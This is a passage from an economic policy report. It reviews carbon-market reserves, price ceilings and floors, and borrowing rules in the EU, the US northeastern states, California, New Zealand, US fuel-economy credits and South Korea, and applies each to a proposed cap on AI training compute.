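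Sudden jumps in the formula cause a separate problem, because the same demand can then lead to different prices. If the surplus is just below a threshold, a slightly higher price can lead firms to save enough allowances to cross it. The EU then withholds a large block of allowances, which supports the higher price. In the simulation, starting prices of €21.0, €21.3 and €21.4 were all consistent with the same demand. The number of cancelled allowances differed by nearly 200 million between the lowest and the highest price, enough to cover about a year of the Netherlands' emissions.

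A large firm could exploit such a jump by buying enough allowances to raise the price a little, so that other firms emitted less and the surplus crossed the threshold. Once the EU had announced the cut in auctions, the firm could sell at a profit. The more gradual formula now in use removes this opportunity at the 833 million threshold.

Cancellation still lowers total emissions compared with a market without it, and Gerlagh and colleagues do not conclude that the EU should give it up. They propose that a government announcing a future cut in demand should reduce the future supply of allowances at the same time. Alternatively, the EU could cancel more allowances as the price falls. An expected drop in demand lowers today's price even if it reduces saving, so a rule based on price would correctly respond by cancelling more allowances.

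### Testing a reserve in the laboratory

Before the EU's reserve opened, Charles Holt and William Shobe compared the two kinds of rule in an experiment, reported in *Price and Quantity “Collars” for Stabilizing Emissions Allowance Prices* (2015). Participants played for real money in a market for emissions allowances, and random shocks affected either single firms or the whole market. Holt and Shobe tested a price collar, which combined a minimum auction price with a soft price ceiling, and a quantity collar, which changed the number of allowances auctioned according to how many unused ones the participants held, much as the EU's reserve does.

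Holt and Shobe (2016), in *Price and quantity collars for stabilizing emission allowance prices*, found that the price collar increased participants' combined gains from the market and made prices less variable. The quantity collar brought no comparable improvement, and in some versions of the experiment it performed worse than having no stabilization rule. Holt and Shobe warn against applying the results too freely to other settings, since the experimental market had a particular structure.

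A market can have a large bank without having too many allowances. Firms in the two-year market save because they expect allowances to be scarce in the second year, but a quantity rule responds to their saving by cutting that year's supply. A price-based rule is less likely to cut supply wrongly, because the price reflects what firms expect as well as how much they have saved.

The experiment also showed that raising the minimum auction price increased the market price even when the minimum was lower than the market price (Salant, Shobe and Uler, 2018, *The Effects of Nonbinding Price Floors*). One possible reason is that a higher minimum limits how much a saver can lose if demand collapses, so allowances become more attractive to hold.

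### The changes of 2026

By 2026, with the cap falling every year, the EU was also worried about having too few allowances. On April 1, the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances in the reserve above 400 million and keep them as a buffer, as Enerdata's *EU Commission seeks to reinforce ETS stability with MSR changes* (2026) reports. The proposal was part of a response to high and volatile energy prices.

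On October 20, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed instead to keep cancellation but raise the limit on the reserve from 400 million to 700 million allowances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). Parliament approved the agreement on November 24 by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions. The stated purpose of the larger reserve is to protect against a shortage in the late 2030s and early 2040s, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*. The Council had promised in October to endorse the agreed text, which takes effect three days after official publication.

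Once the new limit of 700 million allowances applies, a reserve of 400 million can grow by 300 million before the EU cancels any. At the current rate of 190.5 million a year, that would take about 19 months. If the reserve never reaches the limit, all the allowances it takes in will eventually return to the market. The EU's total cap will then be fixed again, and the reserve will affect only when allowances are available. The two institutions want a wider review of the carbon market to consider lowering the limit gradually.

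The EU has also changed the reserve for its second carbon market, which is due to start in 2028 and will cover road transport and buildings. When fewer than 260 million allowances are in circulation, the reserve will release more gradually, to avoid a sudden change at a fixed threshold (The Brussels Times, *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch*, 2026). It can also release up to 40 million allowances, twice as many as before, if the price rises above €45.

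### A reserve for compute allowances

A reserve would be most useful to a compute regulator that had set its first caps too high. The regulator would have little experience to go on, as European governments did in 2005, and developers might build up a surplus of allowances. A reserve with cancellation would gradually reduce that surplus without taking away anyone's allowances. But the formula would respond in the same way if developers were saving allowances for a giant training run.

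Suppose a regulator auctions 100 compute allowances a year and one developer has saved 100. Under a 24 percent rule, the regulator withholds 24 allowances from the next auction. This lowers the maximum total use that year from 200 units to 176, but the developer can still put all 100 saved allowances into one run. The rule restricts its rivals instead, because they have only 76 new allowances to compete for.

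A stricter formula makes this imbalance worse. If the regulator withholds one allowance for every saved one above 21, total use cannot exceed 121, the same limit as when a regulator shrinks the bank to 21 each year. The difference is in who holds the allowances:

| | Saved allowances the developer keeps | New allowances at auction | Most that all developers can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free banking | 100 | 100 | 200 |
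| Reserve that withholds 24% of the bank | 100 | 76 | 176 |
| Reserve that withholds everything above 21 | 100 | 21 | 121 |
| Bank cut to 21 | 21 | 100 | 121 |

In the third row, the developer that saved holds 83 percent of the allowances even if it buys none at auction. A regulator that fears a single very large run should not accept this. The rule would also give a leading developer an extra reason to save, since every allowance it kept would reduce what its rivals could buy. A steelmaker gains little when other firms run short of allowances, but an AI developer might gain a lead of several months.

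The EU's reserve can also take 20 months to respond. At the rate of algorithmic progress cited earlier, a saved allowance would provide nearly five times as much effective compute after that long. Under the EU's timetable, a developer could finish saving in December and start its run in January, eight months before its savings affected any auction. A compute regulator could shorten the delay by collecting data on use every month, but it would still be adjusting the number of new allowances, not the number the developer already had.

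Gerlagh and colleagues' paradox could arise when a regulator announces stricter safety rules in advance. If it announces a per-run ceiling that will take effect in three years, developers expect to need fewer allowances after that date, so they save fewer and use more now. The reserve then takes in fewer allowances and the regulator cancels fewer, which can raise total compute use over the whole period. The regulator could prevent this by reducing its later quotas when it announces the ceiling.

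A reserve that also releases allowances could add to compute use after a surge. Once the developer has spent its 100 saved allowances, the bank is empty and therefore below the lower threshold. The EU's formula would then add roughly 5 percent to the normal yearly quota, just after a year of unusually high compute use. If the cap is meant to limit the pace of progress, the regulator could let the reserve take in allowances without automatically releasing them.

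## Price ceilings and floors: the northeastern US states, California and New Zealand

Regulators in the northeastern United States, California and New Zealand sell extra allowances when the price is high and fewer when it is low, so total emissions depend partly on how much firms will pay. The EU's reserve responds instead to the number of allowances that firms have saved.

### Fixing the price or fixing the quantity

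If a regulator knew exactly what it costs firms to cut emissions, it could get the same result from a fee on each tonne as from a cap. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares the two when the regulator has to estimate. Under a cap, a wrong estimate changes the price that firms pay. Under a fee, it changes how much they emit. If costs and harms rise at a steady rate,

advantage of a fee over a cap = σ² × (c − h) ÷ (2c²).

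Here c is how much the cost of cutting one more tonne rises with each tonne cut, h is how much the harm from one more tonne rises with each tonne emitted, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error in estimating the cost of cutting. A fee is better than a cap if c is larger than h, and worse if c is smaller.

Suppose the regulator expects that, at its target, cutting another tonne will cost $100, which is also the harm a tonne does. The cost rises by $2 with each tonne cut, so c is 2. The regulator's estimate is $10 too low or $10 too high, with equal probability, so σ² is 100. If cutting costs $10 more than expected, firms that face a $100 fee cut five tonnes fewer than the target and save $525. If h is 1, those five tonnes do $512.50 of harm, so the fee is better than the cap by $12.50. If h is 6, they do $575 of harm, so the cap is better by $50. The differences are the same if cutting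 costs $10 less than expected.

Where harm jumps at some point, h is very large and a cap is clearly better. Weitzman argues against using prices in such cases, and his examples include the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralizes an opponent's offence.

Uncertainty about the harm affects a fee and a cap equally, so it drops out of the formula unless harm and the cost of cutting tend to be high at the same time. In the example with h at 1, suppose each tonne also does $10 more harm whenever cutting costs $10 more. The five extra tonnes then do $562.50 of harm, and the cap is better than the fee by $37.50.

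A regulator can also combine a cap with a fee. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposes a scheme in which firms trade a fixed number of allowances but can exceed their holdings by paying a fee, which acts as a price ceiling. The regulator also pays firms a smaller amount for each allowance they leave unused, which acts as a floor. A pure cap and a pure fee are both special cases of this scheme, so a well-chosen combination is never worse than either.

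| Rise in harm per extra tonne (h) | Fee of $100, compared with a cap | Best floor and ceiling | Cap with that floor and ceiling, compared with a cap alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $12.50 better | $96.67 and $103.33 | $16.67 better |
| $6 | $50.00 worse | $92.50 and $107.50 | $6.25 better |

As harm gets steeper (as h rises), the best ceiling allows fewer tonnes above the target. When costs are high, firms exceed the target by 3.3 tonnes if h is 1 and by 1.25 tonnes if h is 6. If h is 98, the best ceiling is $109.80 and firms exceed the target by only a tenth of a tonne, so the regulator might as well have no ceiling.

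These comparisons cover a single period. Williams's *Prices vs Quantities vs Tradable Quantities* extends them to trade between goods that are not perfect substitutes, which can include emissions in different years. If the harm from one good does not depend on the amount of the other, tradable allowances are never the most efficient choice. So for a pollutant that does all its harm in the year it is released, either a fee or a separate cap for each year should be more efficient than bankable allowances. Trade between years keeps total emissions fixed, which has little value when the harm depends on each year's emissions separately.

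### The northeastern states' reserve

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) has capped carbon dioxide from larger power plants since 2009. Ten states between Maryland and Maine took part in 2025, and Virginia rejoined in July 2026. The states sell most allowances at quarterly auctions. By the end of 2025, 94 percent of all allowances had entered the market that way, according to Potomac Economics' *Annual Report on the Market for RGGI CO2 Allowances* (2025).

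Since 2014, the northeastern states have had a soft price ceiling called the cost containment reserve. If firms bid above a trigger price for more allowances than an auction offers, the states add allowances from the reserve, beyond the cap. They refill the reserve every January.

| Year | Trigger price | Reserve allowances sold (million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $4.00 | 5.0 |
| 2015 | $6.00 | 10.0 |
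| 2016–2020 | $8.00 to $10.77 | 0 |
| 2021 | $13.00 | 3.9 |
| 2022 | $13.91 | 0 |
| 2023 | $14.88 | 5.6 |
| 2024 | $15.92 | 8.4 |
| 2025 | $17.03 | 8.1 |
| 2026 (to June) | $18.22 | 7.9 |

In 2021 and 2023, the reserve worked as a ceiling. One auction in each of those years cleared exactly at the trigger price, with some of the reserve left unsold. Since 2024, the first auction of each year has sold the whole reserve. In March 2025 the price was $19.76, almost $3 above the trigger. A year later, firms bid for 3.3 times the number of allowances initially offered, and the price reached $24.99 even with the entire reserve on sale, according to RGGI's *Auction 71 Market Monitor Report* (2026).

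The June 2026 auction had no reserve allowances left, and the price was $35 (RGGI, 2026). Virginia's return added 1.1 million reserve allowances for September, but the price still rose to $37.65, according to *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion for investments* (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, 2026). The RGGI auction calendar lists no reserve allowances for December.

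Firms had spare allowances during this rise. In May, RGGI (2026) estimated that they held about 60 million more than they needed to cover their emissions so far, roughly eight months' worth. They were saving them because the cap will fall steeply and they expect allowances to become more expensive.

### Ceilings in a market with banking

The two-year market described earlier shows why a limited reserve cannot hold down the price when firms can bank. Suppose the regulator introduces a price ceiling of $88. The ceiling can be hard, or it can be soft, with a reserve of 10 allowances per firm.

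| | Price, year 1 | Price, year 2 | Use per firm, year 1 | Use per firm, year 2 | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, no ceiling | $100 | $110 | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Soft ceiling at $88 | $95 | $105 | 65 | 145 | 210 |
| Hard ceiling at $88 | $80 | $88 | 80 | 162 | 242 |

The reserve lowers both prices by about $5 and then runs out. Selling it in the first year would give the same result as selling it in the second, because firms would bank the allowances they did not need yet. This has happened in the northeastern states. According to Potomac Economics, the 15 million reserve allowances sold in 2014 and 2015 added to the surplus that the states later set out to remove.

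The hard ceiling holds, but it halves banking, from 40 allowances per firm to 20, because nobody expects to pay more than $88 in the second year. The regulator sells another 42 allowances per firm that year, so use rises to 162, and the surge is larger even though firms bank less.

Laboratory experiments also suggest that a hard ceiling controls the price better than a soft one. *An Experimental Investigation of Hard and Soft Price Ceilings in Emissions Permit Markets* (Perkis, Cason and Tyner, 2016) found that unlimited sales at a set price restrained high prices more effectively than auctions from a limited reserve. *Price controls and banking in emissions trading* (Stranlund, Murphy and Spraggon, 2014) tested price limits and banking together and found that both reduced price swings between periods. These experiments aimed for steadier prices, but a compute regulator might care more about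 steady use.

It is harder to tell how the states' announcement of a larger reserve affected expected price swings. Implied volatility, a measure of those expectations derived from option prices, fell from 62 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 46 percent in the third, after the announcement. But the second quarter had been unusually turbulent. In April, President Trump ordered the attorney general to identify state laws on carbon emissions, and the allowance price briefly dropped from $23 to $16.50.

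Environmental groups object to the extra emissions. When the states sold 3.9 million reserve allowances in 2021, Acadia Center complained in *RGGI auction sets new highs, demonstrates need for climate and justice reforms* that the sale undermined the programme's environmental integrity.

### Offsetting the bank

The northeastern states set their first caps too high, and by the end of 2013 firms had about 140 million surplus allowances. The states let firms keep the surplus and cut the number of new allowances by the same amount over several years.

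| Surplus to offset | Years of reduced supply | Reduction per year (million) |
|---|---|---|
| Allowances saved from 2009–2011 | 2014–2020 | 8.2 |
| Allowances saved from 2012–2013 | 2015–2020 | 13.7 |
| Allowances left after the 2018–2020 compliance period | 2021–2025 | 19.1, then 14.7 after Virginia left |

The EU's reserve also cuts supply in response to a surplus, using a formula that it applies every year. The northeastern states measured the surplus once and then published a schedule of cuts, so traders knew the supply for the next five to seven years. This method also delayed the cuts. If a firm saved an allowance in 2009, the matching cut might not have come until 2020.

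These reductions helped shrink the bank, but emissions finally drew it down in 2025, when they exceeded the allowances the states auctioned, even with the reserve. Firms held 62 million surplus allowances at the start of that year and 48 million at the end.

### The rules for 2027 onward

In July 2025, the states agreed on rules that take effect in January 2027. According to RGGI's *Program Review*, the cap will start at 69.8 million tons and fall by an average of 8.5 million a year until 2033, then by 2.4 million a year until 2037, when it will be about 9 million. The states will make no further reductions to offset the bank.

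The reserve will have two tiers of about 11.75 million allowances each, before Virginia's share. Their trigger prices will be $19.50 and $29.25 in 2027 and rise by 7 percent a year. Because the size of the reserve is fixed while the cap falls, the two tiers together will equal about a third of the cap in 2027 and 2.6 times the cap in 2037.

| Reserve sales every year | Allowances available in 2037 (million) | Reduction from the 2025 cap |
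|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 89% |
| First tier only | 20.8 | 74% |
| Both tiers | 32.5 | 60% |

Power companies' willingness to pay could therefore influence emissions in 2037 more than the cap does. The September 2026 price was already well above both trigger prices for 2027. Carbon Pulse's *RGGI Market* (2026) reports that after the June auction, the states said they would consider further measures to keep electricity affordable, and futures fell below $40. Traders evidently thought the states might loosen the rules again.

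The states have also changed their protection against low prices. From 2021, they could hold back up to 10 percent of their allowances if the auction price fell below a second trigger, which started at $6. Maine and New Hampshire did not take part in this emissions containment reserve, and the price never fell low enough for the other states to use it. In 2027, the states will replace the reserve with a minimum auction price of $9, up from the current minimum of $2.69. They will sell no allowances below the new minimum and have committed to removing unsold allowances from circulation.

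### California's hard ceiling

California, which runs a joint market with Québec, has a soft ceiling with two tiers and a hard ceiling above them. In 2021, the state set the tiers at $41.40 and $53.20 and the hard ceiling at $65, and all three rise each year by 5 percent plus inflation. The market price has stayed far below them. In November 2026, allowances sold for $32.88, according to Ministère de l'Environnement's *Results of the November 18, 2026 Québec and California Carbon Markets Auction* (2026). California therefore has not yet had to sell unlimited allowances in a shortage.

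California Legislature's *AB 1207* summarizes a law under which the state offers allowances at the price ceiling only after the reserve has run out. Only firms that need the allowances to cover their emissions can buy them, so firms cannot save them for later. The state must spend the revenue on emissions cuts at least as large as the extra emissions these allowances permit.

A compute regulator could easily copy the first condition, which would stop developers from stockpiling allowances bought at the ceiling. The second would be much harder to copy because the regulator would have to find computation outside its cap to reduce, whereas California can pay for emissions cuts outside its market, for example in forestry. If the regulator instead bought back allowances from other developers, those developers would run short and buy replacements at the ceiling.

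California's limit on how many allowances each firm can hold is also a weak safeguard against a surge, because a firm can emit more than its limit during the year and buy the allowances later. The exemption for allowances that cover a firm's own emissions gives the largest emitters the most room. The limit would be stronger in a compute market if developers had to hold all the allowances for a training run before starting it. With a limit of 30 allowances and no exemptions, no run could then exceed 30 units.

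A limit that suits California might be too tight for compute. Hundreds of firms share California's carbon market, so each can manage with a few percent of the annual budget. If only five developers trained large models, an equal share of the compute budget would be 20 percent each.

Holding limits may also explain why allowances for 2029 sold for $33.32 in November, slightly more than current ones, even though firms can save current allowances and use them in 2029 or earlier. California applies separate limits to future years' allowances, so a firm near its limit for current ones could still have bought those for 2029.

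California's legislature authorized the programme in 2006 and extended it in 2017 and 2025. According to ICAP's *California extends cap-and-trade to 2045* (2025), the 2025 law keeps the programme in force until January 1, 2046, renames it "Cap-and-Invest" and requires the state's Air Resources Board (CARB) to consider adjusting the price ceiling. Morgan Lewis' *California Amends Cap-and-Invest Program Reducing Cap on Utilities and Other Large Sources* (2026) reports that CARB has since tightened the cap.

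The level of the ceiling is thus partly a political decision. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Overview of New Updates to Cap And Invest* (2026) notes that the board must also consider further action if it finds that the ceiling or the reserve does not adequately protect consumers. A firm deciding whether to save allowances has to guess how the board would respond to a sharp rise in prices, because saving is less attractive if the firm expects a lower ceiling.

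### New Zealand's reserve and its failed auctions

New Zealand began auctioning allowances in March 2021, with a reserve of seven million and a trigger price of NZ$50. The price passed the trigger that September, and the whole reserve sold at a single auction. In 2022, the government raised the trigger to NZ$70 and again sold the entire reserve.

The market already had a stockpile of well over 100 million allowances, several years' worth of emissions. Forest owners held many of them, because they earn allowances for the carbon their trees absorb. Buyers did not need the reserve allowances immediately, so these sales mostly added to the stockpile. As in the northeastern states, buyers drew on the reserve because of what they expected to pay in future years.

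In December 2022, New Zealand's government rejected official advice to tighten the market and raise the trigger price sharply. The allowance price fell by more than half over the next several months, and none of the four auctions in 2023 sold any allowances. The government reversed its decision in July 2023, after a legal challenge, but demand at auction remained weak. The allowances that sold in 2024 went for the minimum price of NZ$64.

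The reserve sales alone cannot explain this collapse, since the stockpile was already large and the government's decision changed what traders expected. But the sales made the surplus harder to remove. The minimum price later helped, because unsold allowances stayed out of the market and the government cancelled those left over at the end of the year.

### Price limits on compute

A hard ceiling on the price of compute allowances would release extra allowances just when developers most wanted to do large training runs. Suppose a new training method makes very large models far more capable. Developers would bid the price up to the ceiling, and the regulator would then have to sell as many allowances as they wanted. The same discovery could also make each large run more dangerous. Weitzman's comparison shifts towards a cap when harm and the cost of cutting compute use rise together in this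 way.

The ceiling might also have to be very high to deter anyone. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 700 million hours on H100 chips at 40 percent of top speed. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $1.4 billion. A ceiling that added another $1.4 billion might not stop a developer that expected the model to earn many times as much, or that feared falling behind a rival.

If harm rises steeply beyond some size of run, a regulator should offer unlimited allowances only with a separate ceiling on the size of each run. Extra allowances could then allow more runs but not runs above that ceiling, though the additional runs would still undermine a cap on pace.

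A limited reserve caps the extra compute, but one developer could buy all of it. At the northeastern states' June 2026 auction, 46 firms won allowances, and the largest buyer got 10 percent. Because a compute market would have only a handful of developers, the regulator would need to limit how much of the reserve each could buy. It would also have to sell reserve allowances only for immediate use, or developers would bank them for a later run, as firms did in New Zealand.

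There is still a reasonable case for a price ceiling. Nobody knows at what scale a training run becomes dangerous, and that uncertainty can make the expected harm rise more gradually. Suppose a run does $1,000 of harm if it passes a threshold that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 units. Each additional unit within that range then adds $10 of expected harm, which a price can reflect well. A regulator that knew the threshold was exactly 150 units would do better to forbid larger runs. If crossing the threshold could cause a catastrophe, the expected harm per unit might still be so large that a suitable ceiling would rarely take effect.

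A cap that is too tight could also do harm by delaying useful research, leaving expensive chips idle and pushing developers to move abroad. If the regulator announced a price ceiling in advance, developers would at least know what to expect, and the regulator could set it more carefully than an emergency measure like the fee for power plants in Los Angeles.

Countries may disagree about whether to have a price ceiling. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that when several governments regulate a shared pollutant, each does best to apply his original rule to its own costs and harms, if their uncertainties are independent. A country that expected most of the harm from a large run to fall on others would see a fairly flat harm curve and prefer a price, while a treaty body that counted the harm to everyone might prefer a strict cap.

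Price floors don't have this problem, because they reduce the supply of allowances when demand is weak. They also make stockpiling more expensive. If the first cap on compute is too loose, allowances may cost almost nothing, as they did in the EU in 2007, and a developer could buy enough for a giant run several years later. A minimum auction price would prevent this if the regulator sold most allowances at auction and cancelled the unsold ones.

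## Borrowing from future periods: US fuel-economy credits and South Korea's carbon market

A developer that borrows allowances uses the compute first, and the regulator has to rely on the developer to use less later. Most emissions markets forbid borrowing, but two systems have allowed it for years. US fuel-economy rules let carmakers that miss the standard in one year make up the shortfall with credits earned up to three years later, though Congress in effect cancelled the carmakers' debts in 2025. South Korea's carbon market lets firms use some of the next year's allowances.

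### How carmakers borrowed

The Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) rules set an average, in miles per gallon, that each carmaker's new vehicles must reach in each model year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces them. A carmaker earns one credit per vehicle for every tenth of a mile per gallon by which its average exceeds the standard. Under *49 USC 32903*, it can apply credits to any of the three model years before it earned them, or to any of the five after.

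If a carmaker sells 100,000 cars and misses the 2020 standard by one mile per gallon, it is a million credits short. If it sells as many cars in 2023 and beats the standard by the same margin, it can cancel the old shortfall with the new credits, owing no extra credits for the three-year delay.

A carmaker could also use saved credits, move credits between its cars and its light trucks, buy them from another company, or pay a penalty. According to the ICCT, a clean-transport research group, a carmaker that wanted to borrow had to give NHTSA a plan for making up the shortfall. Cars built in the United States must also meet a separate minimum standard. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) doesn't allow purchased credits to count toward that standard, so the carmaker has to make up any shortfall by improving its own cars.

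The rules do not cap total fuel use, because a carmaker can sell more vehicles at the same average fuel economy. But the penalty gave credits a price, much as the cost of holding too few allowances does in an allowance market. In 2024 the penalty was $17 per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon below the standard, according to the law firm Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*. No carmaker therefore had reason to pay more than $17 for a credit, and the million-credit shortfall would have cost $17 million. Carmakers paid more than $1.1 billion in penalties for model years 2011 to 2020.

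### How Congress cancelled the debts

On July 4, 2025, President Trump signed a tax and budget law that set the maximum penalty to $0.00. NHTSA then told carmakers they would face no fines for model year 2022 or later (Reuters, *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties*, 2025). The agency had not yet assessed penalties for those years. A carmaker that fell short in 2022 could still have been planning to repay with credits from its 2025 models, but it no longer needed to.

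The law hurt carmakers that had saved credits. Suppose one carmaker had a million spare credits from 2024, and another was a million short that year and planned to repay them by 2027. Before the law, the spare credits were worth up to $17 million to the second carmaker. Afterwards, the second carmaker owed nothing, and the first had nobody to sell to. If the second carmaker had bought the credits in June 2025, they would have become worthless a month later.

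*NHTSA Proposes Overhaul of Fuel Economy Standards* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, calls the credit market "a nullity" after the change. NHTSA also stopped issuing the notices that add credits to a carmaker's account for model years 2022 onwards, so companies could not complete sales of them. In December 2025, the agency proposed to end trading between carmakers from model year 2028. Just Auto puts Tesla's income from selling regulatory credits at $2.8 billion worldwide, though that includes credits from other programmes.

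In September 2026, NHTSA lowered the fuel-economy standards, including those for 2022 to 2026. Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026) points out that carmakers had already released the vehicles for those years, so the change could not affect their design. It could still turn an old shortfall into a surplus. A fleet that averaged 33 miles per gallon would be 20 credits short per vehicle under a standard of 35, but would have 20 surplus credits per vehicle under a standard of 31. These credits have no use while the penalty is zero. If a later Congress restored the penalty, carmakers might be able to use recent credits to cover a shortfall against a stricter standard.

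Carmakers that expected to miss the standards had pressed for relief for years. In October 2020, their trade association asked NHTSA to delay an increase in the penalty for companies that could not cover a shortfall with credits. NHTSA agreed in January 2021 to wait until model year 2022. NHTSA's *Civil Penalties* (2022), issued under the next administration, reversed the delay and applied the increase from model year 2019. Stellantis, the owner of Chrysler, later paid $190.7 million in penalties for 2019 and 2020. Claims Journal's *US Declares Biden Fuel Economy Rules Exceeded Legal Authority* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Stellantis and the trade group for the three Detroit carmakers supported the Senate proposal to remove the penalties.

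Borrowing gave carmakers up to three years to make up a shortfall, and so more time to get the rules changed before they had to pay. This doesn't prove that borrowing caused the lobbying, because a carmaker facing a fine wants a lower one whether or not it has borrowed.

### Borrowing limits in South Korea

South Korea's carbon market opened in 2015 and covers 813 large emitters. Firms get most of their allowances free and surrender them once a year. According to ICAP's *Korea Emissions Trading System (K-ETS)*, firms can borrow only from later years of the same trading phase, which lasts three to five years. Firms therefore start each phase without owing allowances from the last one.

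In the first phase, from 2015 to 2017, a firm could borrow up to 20 percent of the allowances it had to surrender. The limit fell to 15 percent in 2018, and since 2019 it has depended on how much the firm borrowed the year before:

limit this year = limit last year − half the share borrowed last year.

The limit went back to 15 percent at the start of the third phase in 2021, and the same formula applied in the following years. The fourth phase, which began in 2026, starts at 30 percent, the highest limit so far. The table shows a firm that receives 100 allowances a year in this phase and always borrows as much as it can.

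| Year | Borrowing limit | Emissions covered | Allowances borrowed from next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30% | 142.9 | 42.9 |
| 2027 | 15% | 67.2 | 10.1 |
| 2028 | 7.5% | 97.2 | 7.3 |
| 2029 | 3.75% | 96.3 | 3.6 |
| 2030 | none | 96.4 | 0 |

The firm can cover 143 tonnes in 2026, not 130, because the limit is a share of its emissions and so rises with them. In 2027 it has only 57 of its own allowances left and can borrow far less, so its emissions have to fall by more than half. A firm that borrows nothing in 2026 keeps the 30 percent limit for 2027.

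Borrowing one for one from a firm's own free allocation is fairly safe for the regulator, because the regulator knows what the firm will receive and can deduct the debt from it. It would be riskier if firms had to buy most of their allowances at auction, because a borrower would owe allowances it did not yet have and might not be able to afford. South Korea is moving slowly in that direction, and its power companies will have to buy half of their allowances at auction by 2030.

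The government can also change the borrowing limit when the market is under stress, for instance when the price has stayed for six months at three or more times its average over the previous two years.

### Tying savings to sales

In the early years of South Korea's carbon market, firms with spare allowances tended to hoard them, which left others struggling to find sellers. In 2018, the government offered 5.5 million extra allowances at auction to help firms meet their obligations for 2017, and firms bought 4.7 million. The government also began to cap the allowances a firm could save at a multiple of its net sales (the allowances it sold minus those it bought).

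| Allowances for | Most a firm could save | Share of a surplus it could keep |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 × net sales | 75% |
| 2019 | 2 × net sales | 67% |
| 2020 | 1 × net sales | 50% |
| 2021–2022 | 2 × net sales | 67% |
| 2023–2024 | 1 × net sales | 50% |
| 2025 | 5 × net sales | 83% |
| 2026 | 6 × net sales | 86% |
| 2030 | 10 × net sales | 91% |

A firm with 100 spare allowances in 2023 had to sell 50 to keep the other 50. From 2018 to 2020, a firm could instead save a fixed number if that was more than its sales allowed. A large company, for example, could save 75,000 allowances from 2018. The number of allowances a firm can save for each one it sells rises by one each year from 2026 to 2030. Firms that are short of allowances do not have to sell any in order to save.

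The rule encourages firms to sell allowances but does not increase demand for them, so the price falls when most firms have too many. Emissions were 572 million tonnes in 2022 and 550 million in 2023, below the annual cap of 584.5 million, which excludes reserves. The government set temporary price floors twice in 2023, at 7,020 won (about $5) in July and 7,750 won in November. It had also set two in 2021, at 12,900 won in April and 9,450 won in June.

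These price falls resemble those in the EU in 2007, where firms could not save their surplus at all. The price has risen since the government loosened the rule. A 2025 allowance cost 8,580 won in August 2025 and 12,750 won in February 2026, according to Eco-Business' *South Korea carbon prices jump nearly 50 per cent*, which links the rise to tighter limits in the new phase. The effects of the looser rule and the tighter limits are hard to separate, because a firm that expects scarcity will pay more for an allowance only if it can save it for later.

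China has a similar rule. It allowed borrowing only in 2021 and 2022, and since 2024 power companies have been able to save 10,000 tonnes' worth of allowances plus 1.5 times their net sales from 2019 to 2024, according to ICAP's *Compare ETS*.

In a compute market, a sales condition would make it harder for one developer to withhold allowances its rivals need. It would do less to prevent a surge, because even the strictest version lets a developer keep half its surplus.

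### Why firms that can borrow use too much too early

Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, found that firms free to move emissions between years will in many cases emit too much early and too little later. Suppose a tonne of emissions does $100 of harm in whichever year a firm emits it, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Emitting it this year instead of next costs society about $9 more in today's money. A firm that borrows one allowance and returns one a year later does not pay that $9, so it borrows too much.

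The effect builds up over time. Suppose the firms from the two-year market keep their first-year demand and each receive 100 allowances a year for ten years. Without borrowing, each firm uses 100 a year and the price stays at $60. With free borrowing, the price rises by 10 percent a year, as Rubin's earlier model predicts, from about $38 to $89. Each firm uses 122 allowances in the first year and 71 in the tenth.

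Under the trading ratio Kling and Rubin proposed, a firm in the ten-year example that borrows one allowance returns 1.1 allowances after one year, or 1.33 after three. Firms then gain nothing by borrowing, so they use 100 allowances a year.

When demand grows quickly, as in the original two-year market, firms save allowances instead of borrowing them. Demand for compute has grown so fast that developers as a group might also prefer to save under a flat cap.

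Better algorithms also make borrowing less attractive, because the allowance a developer gives up three years later would have provided far more effective compute than the one it borrows now. The developers most likely to borrow anyway are those that urgently want a lead over their rivals or doubt they will ever have to repay, and a regulator has good reason to worry about both groups.

### Borrowing for a large training run

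Borrowing would let a developer do its largest run in the market's first year. The table shows how much compute a developer with 100 allowances a year could use that year.

| Borrowing rule | Most it could use in year 1 |
|---|---|
| No borrowing | 100 |
| Up to three years ahead, one for one | 400 |
| Up to three years ahead, with 10% interest a year | 349 |
| Up to three years ahead, with the debt doubling every year | 188 |
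| Up to 30% of use, as in South Korea in 2026 | 143 |
| Up to 5% of the year's allocation | 105 |

Charging interest on borrowed allowances solves the problem in Kling and Rubin's model, but it barely limits the size of a single training run, which is what a regulator worried about one large run needs to limit. Interest makes firms repay more allowances the longer they borrow. Even if the debt doubled every year, a developer could still use almost twice its annual quota in one year by borrowing from future years.

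A developer could also do a 400-unit run by saving its allowances for three years and using everything in the fourth. That run would be more powerful because of three more years of algorithmic progress, but the regulator would see the savings grow and have time to respond. With borrowing, the run could start a few weeks after the market opened, when the regulator had little experience and researchers had spent less time developing tests and safeguards. The developer would still need enough chips, and only a few companies might have them in the first year.

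A developer that borrows allowances to train a model keeps that model whether or not it repays them. A carmaker that repays its credits makes up, at least roughly, for the extra fuel its earlier cars burn, but stopping training for three years does not make a developer's existing model any less capable.

A developer that owed 300 allowances would have to stop training for three years or buy allowances from its rivals. By the time repayment was due, it might be the leading AI company, with a model that government departments and thousands of businesses used every day. Its government would be reluctant to let foreign rivals catch up while the developer repaid. Congress released the carmakers from their debts when much less was at stake.

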